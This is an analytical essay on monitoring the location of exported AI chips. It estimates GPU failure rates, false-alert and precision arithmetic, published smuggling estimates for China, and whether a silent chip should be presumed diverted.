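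Failed jobs are far more common than removed chips. On Delta, Cui and colleagues counted 4,322 jobs that failed because of GPU errors. Wan and colleagues studied 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. They recorded 19,968 errors in CUDA, the software through which programs use Nvidia's GPUs, and 9,582 restarts by staff to change code or data. Only 76 incidents involved an unavailable GPU, and ByteDance may have recovered many of those GPUs without removing them.

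A failed job does not necessarily raise a location alert, because the chip often stays where it is and keeps working. *Leto* (2026), which describes a method for resuming training on the same machines, cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent. The mix of faults varies widely between clusters.

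The remaining faults need more than a restart. According to Lablup, which sorts Nvidia's error codes by remedy, a GPU whose internal controller stops responding needs a reset, and one that has dropped off its server's internal connection needs a reboot of the whole server. Either fault could cause the chip to miss a check and then answer the next one. Cui and colleagues describe one recovery that took 2 minutes and others that took 19 and 23 hours, mostly because staff had to let other jobs on the server finish before they could reboot it.

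Delta's A100 servers were available 99.4 percent of the time, so in a hall of 2,000 similar chips, about 12 would be out of service at any moment. If all 12 were silent, a monitor that checked once a day and counted every missed reply would record about 4,400 alerts a year, compared with about nine chips that actually left. The actual number of alerts would be lower, because an out-of-service server that is waiting for its last job to finish can still reply.

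Other published measures come from larger fleets. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with two AI clusters, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan, a retired American supercomputer.

| Fleet | What the figure covers | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 1,056 A100s and H100s | Chips replaced | 0.45% a year | Cui and colleagues |
| Korean cluster, 504 B200s | Failures of any kind | 17 in 55 days | Lablup |
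| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions to one training job | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* |
| IBM, Vela and Blue Vela clusters | Hardware failures, many needing vendor repair | 2–5% a month | *ReviveMoE* |
| BlueLM cluster, thousands of GPUs | Hardware failures | 0.1% a day, down from 2% | *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* |
| Titan, 18,688 older GPUs, 2012–2019 | Average time before a GPU failed | 2.8 years | *GATE* |

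Only the Delta figure counts chips that left their servers for good. If a monitor mistook the BlueLM rate for a removal rate, it would expect 730 of 2,000 chips to leave in a year instead of nine, and a smuggler could take hundreds without exceeding the expected number. Delta's 0.45 percent shouldn't be relied on for every model, though, because a weak generation of hardware can fail at a rate of around a third a year, as happened on Titan. The monitor should estimate replacements separately for each chip model, ideally from the maker's repair records.

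Even a low failure rate means constant work in a big fleet. Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, point out in their conference talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 percent guarantees a failure every day.

### Notices, repair records and shared outages

The data center's operator knows about most of these events in advance, so the easiest way to prevent alerts is for the operator to notify the monitor. A move notice should list the identity of every chip, the old and new sites, the carrier, the license that allows the move, and the dates on which the chips will stop and resume responding. Between those dates, the monitor doesn't treat silence as an alert, but it still acts on a reply from any location the notice doesn't list. The usual rules apply again after the last date.

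Maintenance windows work the same way over hours or days. Each window should list specific servers and have a fixed end. Otherwise a data center operator could declare its whole site under maintenance all year, out of laziness or to hide something. One extension is ordinary, since spare parts arrive late, but a third extension for the same server should prompt a question.

Repairs need a record that links the old chip's identity to the new one's and gives the site, the date of the swap and the maker's repair number. The replacement can then take over the old chip's register entry, while the old chip gets a temporary entry at the repair depot. If the maker later sends the old chip to someone else, the maker has to update that entry. A repair shop that swaps a board with eight GPUs must link all eight pairs, because for any pair it misses, the old chip will seem to be missing and the new one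 will seem to have no recorded origin.

The monitor can use its own data to identify unplanned outages. Before opening a case, it should check whether chips belonging to unrelated customers failed at about the same time and, if so, what they have in common, such as a landmark, internet provider, building, firmware version or certificate. If 40 customers in six countries lose contact within an hour of a firmware release, the monitor should call the chipmaker before calling any of the customers. During a confirmed outage, it should pause the alert clock but not record the missed checks as passes. The repair time in Huizenga's amendment allows for such a pause.

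Waiting for several missed replies before raising an alert filters out most brief interruptions. Sun and colleagues tested a similar rule in their system for predicting GPU faults, which issues a warning only when enough of its latest risk scores are high. For one type of memory fault, the rule raised the share of correct warnings from 29 to 61 percent but lowered the share of faults caught from 69 to 42 percent. A location monitor should lose less by waiting, because a smuggled chip that someone keeps offline will still be silent the next day. With daily checks, requiring three misses in a row would have prevented an alert even during Delta's 23-hour recovery, but it would also give a thief two extra days.

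None of these notices is proof by itself, because a diverter can fill in the same forms. Avellar and Grunewald warn of forged export documents, and in the Super Micro case even the servers were allegedly fake. It therefore helps to ask who else can confirm each record.

| Record | How a diverter could supply it | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Move notice or maintenance ticket | Write it | Signed replies from the stated site by the stated date |
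| Inventory log or photograph of spares | Invent entries or photograph dummies | A signed reply from a spare that the monitor picks |
| Waybill or bill of lading | Forge it, or ship a box of something else | The carrier for the shipment, the recipient for its contents |
| Repair order | Open a real order and never send the chip | The maker's record of receiving that chip |
| Destruction certificate | Forge it or pay for a false one | The recycler's own list of serial numbers |
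| Report of a power or network outage | Write it | The utility, the internet provider or other tenants |

Signed replies are the strongest of these confirmations, but a dead chip can't send one. The four A100s that left Delta would not start, so a repair depot would have had to identify them from markings on the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone can remove a chip's identifier and attach it to a different chip. A maker that receives a dead chip should therefore examine the board as well as the label before confirming the return.

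Many data centers don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rule for exports doesn't cover such logs. Companies in the Data Center Validated End User program, which gives approved data centers easier access to chips, do have to keep these logs and report twice a year. Extending that duty to other large buyers would give the monitor records to compare with a claim that 200 silent chips are on a shelf, though it would still need to confirm in person that the chips are there.

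### One case from 2,000 alerts

Repeated alerts from one chip are simple to merge. Cui and colleagues count identical error messages from the same GPU as one error if each comes within five seconds of the previous one. Location alerts need much longer intervals, and the monitor also has to merge alerts across chips. It can reasonably group two chips into one case based on a shared owner and site, a last reply at about the same time, and a shared network or firmware version. A move notice is a better basis because it lists the chips that belong together.

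Suppose a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur moves 2,000 GPUs, in 250 servers, to a new hall 12 km away. The monitor checks every chip at noon each day and raises an alert for any chip that misses three checks in a row. Staff switch off the old hall on a Friday evening. The chips miss their checks on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, and the monitor raises 2,000 alerts.

The chips all share an owner, a site and a network, and all last replied on Friday, so the monitor opens one case. If the company forgot to send a notice of the move, an analyst calls once to ask for the list of chips, the new address and the hall's reopening date. A notice on file would have prevented the alerts, and the monitor would wait until the reopening date. The notice would help even more if the company moved 200 chips each weekend, because grouping chips by the time of their last reply would then produce ten cases.

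The company expects to finish on the second Friday. By noon that day, 1,960 chips in 245 servers have responded, and checks against the landmark in Kuala Lumpur confirm they are in the area. These checks can't distinguish the new hall from the old one, but the license covers both addresses. Without a local landmark, network traffic routed through Hong Kong could leave the chips' location unconfirmed, and any resulting alerts would belong to the same case.

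Five servers with 40 chips are still silent. The company says two were damaged in the move, and the server builder confirms that both are at its repair depot with all 16 chips inside. Two more are running but blocked by a firewall rule copied from another part of the site. An engineer corrects the rule and their 16 chips respond on Saturday, but nobody can find the fifth server.

The monitor should clear chips one at a time as evidence arrives, and keep the case open for the eight that are still missing. Although 98 percent of the chips came back on time and most of the others have a good explanation, that explanation doesn't cover the last server.

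## Estimating how many alerts will come and how many will be real

The move near Kuala Lumpur produced 2,000 alerts and left eight chips that nobody could find. Anyone planning a monitoring service has to estimate that kind of ratio for a whole fleet before any alerts arrive. The estimate depends on the sensitivity, the false-alert rate and the base rate, which is the share of monitored chips diverted in a stated period.

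Call the base rate p, the sensitivity s and the false-alert rate f, all for the same period. In a fleet of N chips, Np are diverted, and sNp of those raise an alert. The other N(1 − p) are lawful, and fN(1 − p) of them raise one too. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a service monitors one million chips for a year, flags 80 percent of the diverted ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. Both percentages are assumptions.

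| Base rate | Diverted chips | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 47,500 | 45.7% |

At a base rate of 0.5 percent, a flagged chip picked at random has about a 1 in 13 chance of having been diverted. The number of false alerts hardly changes between rows because nearly all the chips are lawful in each one, so a monitor would get about 50,000 alerts a year even if smuggling stopped.

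To see which input matters most, it helps to write the same formula as a ratio:

true alerts / false alerts = (s / f) × p / (1 − p)

The term s/f is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable an alert is if a chip was diverted than if it was not. Here it is 16. Halving the false-alert rate doubles the ratio of true to false alerts, and doubling the base rate approximately doubles it. Raising sensitivity can help much less because it is already 80 percent. At the middle base rate, raising it to 100 percent lifts precision only from 7.4 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alert rate from 5 percent to 1 percent lifts precision to 28.7 percent. For half of all alerts to be real at that base rate, the false-alert rate would have to be about 0.4 percent a year.

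The base rate is the biggest source of uncertainty in the forecast, since plausible values differ by a factor of 50, but the operator can't control it. Money spent on improving precision should therefore go toward reducing false alerts. Sensitivity still matters because nobody investigates diverted chips that don't raise an alert. At 80 percent sensitivity, that is 1,000 of the 5,000.

Precision can also be low because the service is working. If monitoring deters most smugglers and the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, precision falls from 7.4 to 1.6 percent.

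### Counting checks, chips and sites

Limiting false alerts to 5 percent of lawful chips a year requires a very reliable check. If each check wrongly fails a lawful chip with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure in n checks is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. An error rate of 0.1 percent per check gives 5 percent a year if the checks are weekly, but 31 percent if they are daily. A check that is right 99 percent of the time would flag 97 percent of lawful chips within a year if used daily. To stay at 5 percent with daily checks, the error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 7,000.

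An operator could truthfully report very different success rates from the same results, depending on whether it counts failed checks or chips with a failed check. With daily checks and the 0.1 percent error rate, if 4,000 diverted chips each stay silent for half a year, they fail about 728,000 checks. The lawful chips fail about 363,000, so two-thirds of all failed checks come from diverted chips. But the lawful failures are spread over roughly 304,000 different chips, so only 1.3 percent of the chips with a failed check are diverted.

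Counting sites causes a different problem, because practically every site would have an alert. If the million chips sit in 500 data centers of 2,000 each, a 5 percent false-alert rate flags 100 lawful chips at the average site every year. Knowing that a site had an alert would therefore do little to distinguish it from other sites.

Diverted chips also tend to leave in batches. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips that turned up in a Shanghai data center. The rack's builder, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. A location check could have raised 72 true alerts about this one event.

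If all 4,000 true alerts in the middle row of the first table came from racks like that one, they would form about 56 cases. If the 49,750 false alerts came from single chips with unrelated faults, each would be its own case, and 0.1 percent of all cases would be real. If they instead came from outages that each silenced a site of 2,000 chips, they would form about 25 cases, and 69 percent of all cases would be real. Precision per chip is 7.4 percent in both scenarios.

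The chip is the right unit for the formula because p, s and f are all shares of chips, but the number of cases is a better guide to the workload. A published precision figure needs a stated unit and period so that readers can compare it with others.

### Faults that many chips share

Shared faults change how false alerts arrive, but not their average number if each chip's own error rate stays the same. With independent errors, the 49,750 false alerts would come in at about 136 a day, and the yearly total would nearly always be within 1 percent of the average.

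Suppose instead that a fault always silences a whole site of 2,000 chips, and that each site has a 5 percent chance of one fault a year. The average is still 49,750 alerts a year, but they now come in about 25 bursts of 2,000. There might be 30,000 in one year and 70,000 in the next.

Real faults fall somewhere in between. If errors within a group of m chips have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

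1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with independent errors. For sites of 2,000 chips and a weak correlation of 0.1, that is about 201, which makes the typical swing 14 times as wide.

The same factor reduces how much information a trial provides. If the 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sat in sites of 2,000, with a correlation of 0.1 between chips at the same site, a trial on them would estimate the false-alert rate only about as precisely as a trial on 500 independent chips. A trial could also miss the worst faults. A bad firmware release that silenced a fifth of the million-chip fleet would raise 200,000 alerts overnight, as many as would otherwise be expected in four years.

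Waiting for repeated failures prevents fewer false alerts when failures are correlated over time. If checks on lawful chips fail 1 percent of the time and failures are independent, two in a row fail only 0.01 percent of the time. But lasting faults, such as network detours, make failures repeat. If half of the lawful chips that fail one check also fail the next, two in a row fail 0.5 percent of the time, so requiring a second failure only halves the error rate instead of dividing it by 100.

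The effect of a repeat rule on precision depends on the mix of brief and lasting faults. If brief faults cause 4 percentage points of the 5 percent false-alert rate and lasting faults cause 1, a rule that removes the brief faults cuts the rate to 1 percent. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, precision then rises from 7.4 to 28.7 percent. If the split is reversed, precision rises only to 9.1 percent, and a third or fourth repeat would not raise it further.

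### What the smuggling estimates count

Nobody has a full count of diverted chips, so estimates of the base rate start from known cases of smuggling. In the most detailed public attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one.

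Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted that total for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed that about 25 percent of smuggling had been detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

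The resale-side estimate multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added a share for chips that buyers import without a vendor. The median result was 700,000 chips.

Both calculations are Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times using random values from each uncertain range. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion side. It notes that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing would be fully justified only if the two sides' errors were unrelated. They probably aren't, because both sides use some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is likely wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

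The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI puts it at 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If the rate is 10 percent, total smuggling is ten times what investigators have found, and if it is 80 percent, the total is 1.25 times what they have found.

Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged computing power. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two amounts. Prosecutors also wrote that most of the servers reached China, so Epoch AI assumes a total of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion did.

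The other big case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them in late 2025, and that Epoch AI counted the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. But two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers.

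The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 as a diversion risk but has not presented evidence of diversion, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Its missing chips account for 39 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and the model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

### Earlier, higher and narrower figures

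The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. It simulated small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies set up as fronts. As a cross-check, it found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

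Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. But Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

The base rate can change quickly. An older CNAS paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), guessed that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, or plausibly the low thousands, out of about one million such chips exported worldwide. That is roughly 0.1 percent, the lowest base rate in the first table. The CNAS median for 2024 is at least dozens of times higher.

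Newer claims are much higher than Epoch AI's median. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) repeated this figure in *No Red Flags* on 4 December. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million GPUs by dividing by the rated power of the chips alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, there would be far fewer GPUs. SemiAnalysis had not disclosed a chip count when Tom's Hardware wrote about it, so basing a forecast on this figure would be risky.

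Grunewald also relays a report that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report relies on two people who know her, and the chips may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the report is right and the overlap is small, the alleged cases alone would come close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips for all smuggling through 2025.

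Trade records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one confesses or gets caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in Epoch AI's entry for Super Micro, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips. Some of the gap could reflect lawful trade, since customs agencies don't always record origin and destination in the same way.

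Counts of documented purchases are at the other extreme. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a minimum for one kind of buyer, so it is almost no help in estimating the total.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
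| CNAS, 2023 paper | Chips smuggled into China, best guess | 2023 | Hundreds, plausibly low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 paper | Chips smuggled into China, modeled | 2024 | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China, modeled | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled into China, modeled | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
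| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia hardware in China | Up to late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts |
| Juniewicz | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian server records | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion |
| C4ADS | Documented purchases by Chinese institutions | July 2025–January 2026 | At least 56 chips |

### Nvidia's half of one percent

In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion was insignificant, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson didn't explain how Nvidia calculated this figure, but mentioned "tens of millions of GPUs" in service in approved countries, which may be the denominator. Half a percent of 20 million GPUs is 100,000. If so, Nvidia's claim could be true even if smuggling is large-scale.

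The bigger weakness is relying only on court cases. US prosecutors have brought only about six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. Cases also arrive late. In October 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. A share calculated from court records the month before would have left those servers out.

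Nvidia's position has since shifted. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports. His statement settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often.

### Turning a smuggling estimate into a base rate

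Forecasts based on the same smuggling can differ widely depending on whether they use a cumulative total, a yearly rate or only the prosecuted cases. Suppose smugglers divert 5,000 chips a year for three years from a steady fleet of one million, and prosecutors eventually bring cases over a quarter of them. The cumulative total is 15,000 chips, or 1.5 percent of the fleet. The yearly rate is 0.5 percent, or 0.125 percent if only prosecuted chips are counted. With the earlier sensitivity and false-alert rate, these three rates give precisions of 20, 7 and 2 percent, respectively. The right answer is 7 percent, because it counts all the chips diverted in a year and the false-alert rate is also yearly.

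The cumulative share belongs in the formula only for the first check after a rule change. If a new rule required every chip already abroad to answer a check, the chips diverted in all earlier years would fail along with the latest ones. After that first check, the service should expect only new diversion.

Epoch AI estimates that its cumulative figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents was roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. Its median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, or 2.2 percent of that total. A base rate of 2.2 percent gives a precision of 26 percent. The 90 percent interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million, which would put precision between 12 and 50 percent.

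That conversion is crude for two reasons. First, the world total includes chips in the United States, which an export monitor wouldn't cover. If half of the total is in the United States, the base rate for exported chips doubles to 4.4 percent and precision rises to 42 percent. Second, computing power is a poor stand-in for the number of chips, because each chip can raise its own alert whatever its power. Epoch AI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 correspond to 280,000 chips.

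The total stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI finding that the 8-bit computing power of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, even if all smuggling had stopped at the start of 2026, the smuggled share would have fallen from 3 percent to about 1.9 percent by the middle of the year. Dividing an old estimate of the smuggled total by the current stock therefore understates the smuggled share.

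Epoch AI also counts only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. That use was generally lawful when Epoch published its estimate but may now require a license. Suppose that in the million-chip fleet, another 5,000 chips serve Chinese companies abroad without a required license. The base rate doubles to 1 percent, but location checks can't detect the added chips because they never move, so sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 percent. Precision stays at about 7.5 percent, but the service misses 6,000 diverted chips instead of 1,000.

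For the next few years, a planner would do better to use a range of base rates, from 0.1 to 5 percent, than a single figure. Nvidia's 0.5 percent is probably too low for 2025 because it leaves out cases that never reached court. But it could be about right for a monitored fleet if smugglers move to chips without the software.

Random inspections could replace some of this guesswork. CNAS's 2023 paper gives the number of inspections needed to find at least one smuggled chip as

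ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − d)

where c is the desired confidence and d is the share of chips smuggled. For 90 percent confidence when 1 percent of chips are missing, that comes to 229. Measuring the share takes many more. If inspectors picked 10,000 chips at random and confirmed that 50 were diverted, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.37 to 0.66 percent. At the $200 per inspection that CNAS assumes, this would cost $2 million plus almost $11 million a year for staff and equipment. That seems cheap next to enforcement decisions that rest on a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion.

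### Why countries and customers differ

An average base rate can hide big differences between groups of customers. Suppose that established cloud companies hold 900,000 of the million chips and lose 0.05 percent of them a year to diversion, while resellers and new companies hold 100,000 and lose 4.55 percent. These figures are invented, but they give the same total of 5,000 diverted chips as before.

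| Holder | Chips | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established cloud companies | 900,000 | 0.05% | 360 | 44,978 | 0.8% |
| Resellers and new companies | 100,000 | 4.55% | 3,640 | 4,773 | 43% |

The overall precision of 7.4 percent is far from the precision of either group. An alert from the smaller group is more than 50 times as likely to be real as one from the larger group, and the smaller group produces 91 percent of the true alerts.

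Some evidence supports a split like this. In Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Huang says the supply chain has "all sorts of leakages" beyond Nvidia's direct customers, where the company can see very little. He has an obvious interest in placing the problem there. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear business use for.

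The size of an order can be a good reason to use a higher base rate for a customer such as OBON, the Bangkok company that allegedly received the Super Micro servers. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials think OBON's purchases would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center space, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Some startups do buy servers before their buildings are ready, so the order alone doesn't prove diversion.

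Official partner status is a less useful guide to whether an alert is real. Megaspeed was an Nvidia cloud partner, and so was Aperia, a Singapore company whose chief executive has been charged over an alleged smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. If a monitor had assigned every official partner the 0.05 percent rate, it would have treated alerts from both companies as almost certainly false.

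The base rate also differs by country, because smugglers need a place that can lawfully import the chips and has routes to China. The Rakyat Post reports that BIS has issued interim rules that apply to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil. The alleged cases support a higher base rate for at least Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but they are too few to rank the five countries and partly reflect where investigators have looked. The country on the paperwork can also be wrong from the start. In a Taiwanese case that Tom's Hardware describes, the suspects allegedly declared Japan as the destination for servers bound for China, and 74 of the 130 servers reached China. A register built from those export documents would have counted the diverted chips as being in Japan.

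False-alert rates probably vary between customers as well. A new company in a rented hall may have worse network connections and less complete repair records than a large cloud provider. If the resellers and new companies in the example had a false-alert rate of 15 percent instead of 5, the precision of their alerts would fall from 43 to 20 percent. A trial limited to large, cooperative companies would not reveal that difference.

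## Should a silent chip be presumed diverted?

Unlike a chip that responds from the wrong place, a silent chip gives investigators no measurement. Anyone who has diverted a chip has good reason to keep it silent, but lawful owners also have silent chips in storage, under repair and on closed networks. The monitor has to decide how strongly silence suggests diversion, and what the holder (the company responsible for the chip) should have to do when a chip goes silent.

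### Four possible consequences

Under the mildest rule, silence only raises suspicion. The monitor moves the chip up its list of cases to investigate, and the holder may never hear about it. A stricter rule would require the holder to explain, by a set date, where the chip is and why it has stopped responding. A holder who failed to explain would break the rule even if the chip had never moved.

BIS could also shift the burden of proof to the holder of a silent chip through a rebuttable presumption, treating the chip as diverted until the holder produced evidence that it was not. In US federal civil trials, a presumption usually requires the other side to produce some evidence, but whoever brought the claim still has to persuade the court. A stronger presumption would require the holder to prove that the chip had not been diverted, and the holder would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced.

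The harshest rule would let silence establish a violation. BIS could then fine the holder for diversion without ever learning where the chip went.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act don't seem to want silent chips presumed diverted. The Center for AI Safety describes a system in which companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a similar trigger for notification in the bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Whether a month of silence is credible evidence depends partly on arithmetic.

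### What a month of silence is worth

Assume that 0.5 percent of chips have been diverted, and that over a year 90 percent of diverted chips and 2 percent of lawful ones go silent for at least 30 days. In a fleet of one million, 4,500 of the 5,000 diverted chips and 19,900 of the 995,000 lawful ones would go silent. A chip that has been silent for 30 days would therefore have about an 18 percent chance of having been diverted (4,500 out of 24,400).

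The likelihood ratio is 90/2, so silence multiplies the odds of diversion by 45, from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 4.4.

The monitor then writes to the holders of all the silent chips. Suppose it gets no answer for 60 percent of the diverted chips and 6 percent of the lawful ones. The unanswered letters concern 2,700 diverted chips and 1,194 lawful ones, so the probability of diversion for these chips rises to 69 percent. Only the ratio between the two rates affects this result, so 50 and 5 percent would also give 69 percent. If the holder does answer, the probability falls only to 9 percent, because diverters can also reply.

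Multiplying the two ratios assumes that lawful holders of silent chips answer letters as reliably as other lawful holders, but some won't. A cloud company that goes bankrupt may switch off its servers and stop answering letters in the same week. If diverters were only three times as likely as lawful holders of silent chips to leave a letter unanswered, the probability of diversion would be 40 percent instead of 69.

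The base rate matters even more:

| Base rate | After 30 days of silence | After an unanswered letter as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 69% |
| 5% | 70% | 96% |

To impose a civil penalty in a contested case, BIS must show that a violation is more likely than not. A probability of 69 percent appears to meet that standard, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty, since 31 percent of the chips in that group are lawful and the calculation can't show which ones. Courts have long been wary of such evidence. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case, a woman sued over a crash caused by a bus she couldn't identify. The defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street, but the court held that the odds alone were not enough.

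### One chip, a whole site and a known outage

The figures of 90 and 2 percent are averages over very different situations. The next table splits them up, again with assumed numbers. The second and third columns give the shares of diverted chips and lawful chips, respectively, that show each pattern, and every row assumes a base rate of 0.5 percent.

| What the monitor sees | Diverted chips | Lawful chips | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diversion |
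|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 30-day silence | 90% | 2% | 45 | 18% |
| One silent chip in a working rack | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 2% |
| Some servers silent at a working site | 58% | 1% | 58 | 23% |
| Whole site silent, no known outage | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 23% |
| Whole site silent, confirmed outage | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Never enrolled, 30 days after delivery | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Never enrolled, six months after delivery | 90% | 3% | 30 | 13% |

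A single silent chip among working neighbors is weak evidence of diversion, because diverted chips mostly leave in whole servers or racks, while individual GPUs often fail. The 0.5 percent in the table is close to the replacement rate on the Delta system. The figure should be higher for a GPU sold as a separate card, which one employee could carry out in a bag, than for one mounted on a board with seven others.

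When a whole site goes silent, it provides roughly one observation, because chips that share a power supply and an internet connection go silent together. If each chip's silence were counted as independent evidence, two would multiply the odds of diversion by 45 twice and raise its probability to 91 percent, and 2,000 would make it virtually certain. The unanswered letter is also one piece of evidence, however many chips it lists.

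During a confirmed power cut, every chip at the site is silent whether or not it has been diverted. The silence is therefore not evidence either way, and the probability of diversion stays at 0.5 percent. It doesn't fall lower because a smuggler could use the outage as cover to remove some servers. The count of silent days restarts when the power returns. A group of servers still silent 30 days after their neighbors have returned belongs in the row for some servers silent at a working site.

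### Chips that never enrolled

When a chip goes silent, its last known position and condition are still on record. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which cites The Register, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects each GPU's power draw, temperature, hardware condition and network delay, and signs the data with a certificate built into the chip. These readings could help explain the silence. Days of worsening hardware errors on one GPU would suggest that it died. If eight healthy GPUs stop in the same second, they have probably lost power or been unplugged.

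For a chip that has never enrolled, the monitor has only the paperwork and can't tell whether the chip ever reached its registered site. This may be the more important kind of silence, because some of the biggest alleged diversions could have looked this way, including the roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia's auditors at first couldn't find. If enrollment had been compulsory, that gap would have been visible from the start, and Nvidia could have asked about it before shipping more.

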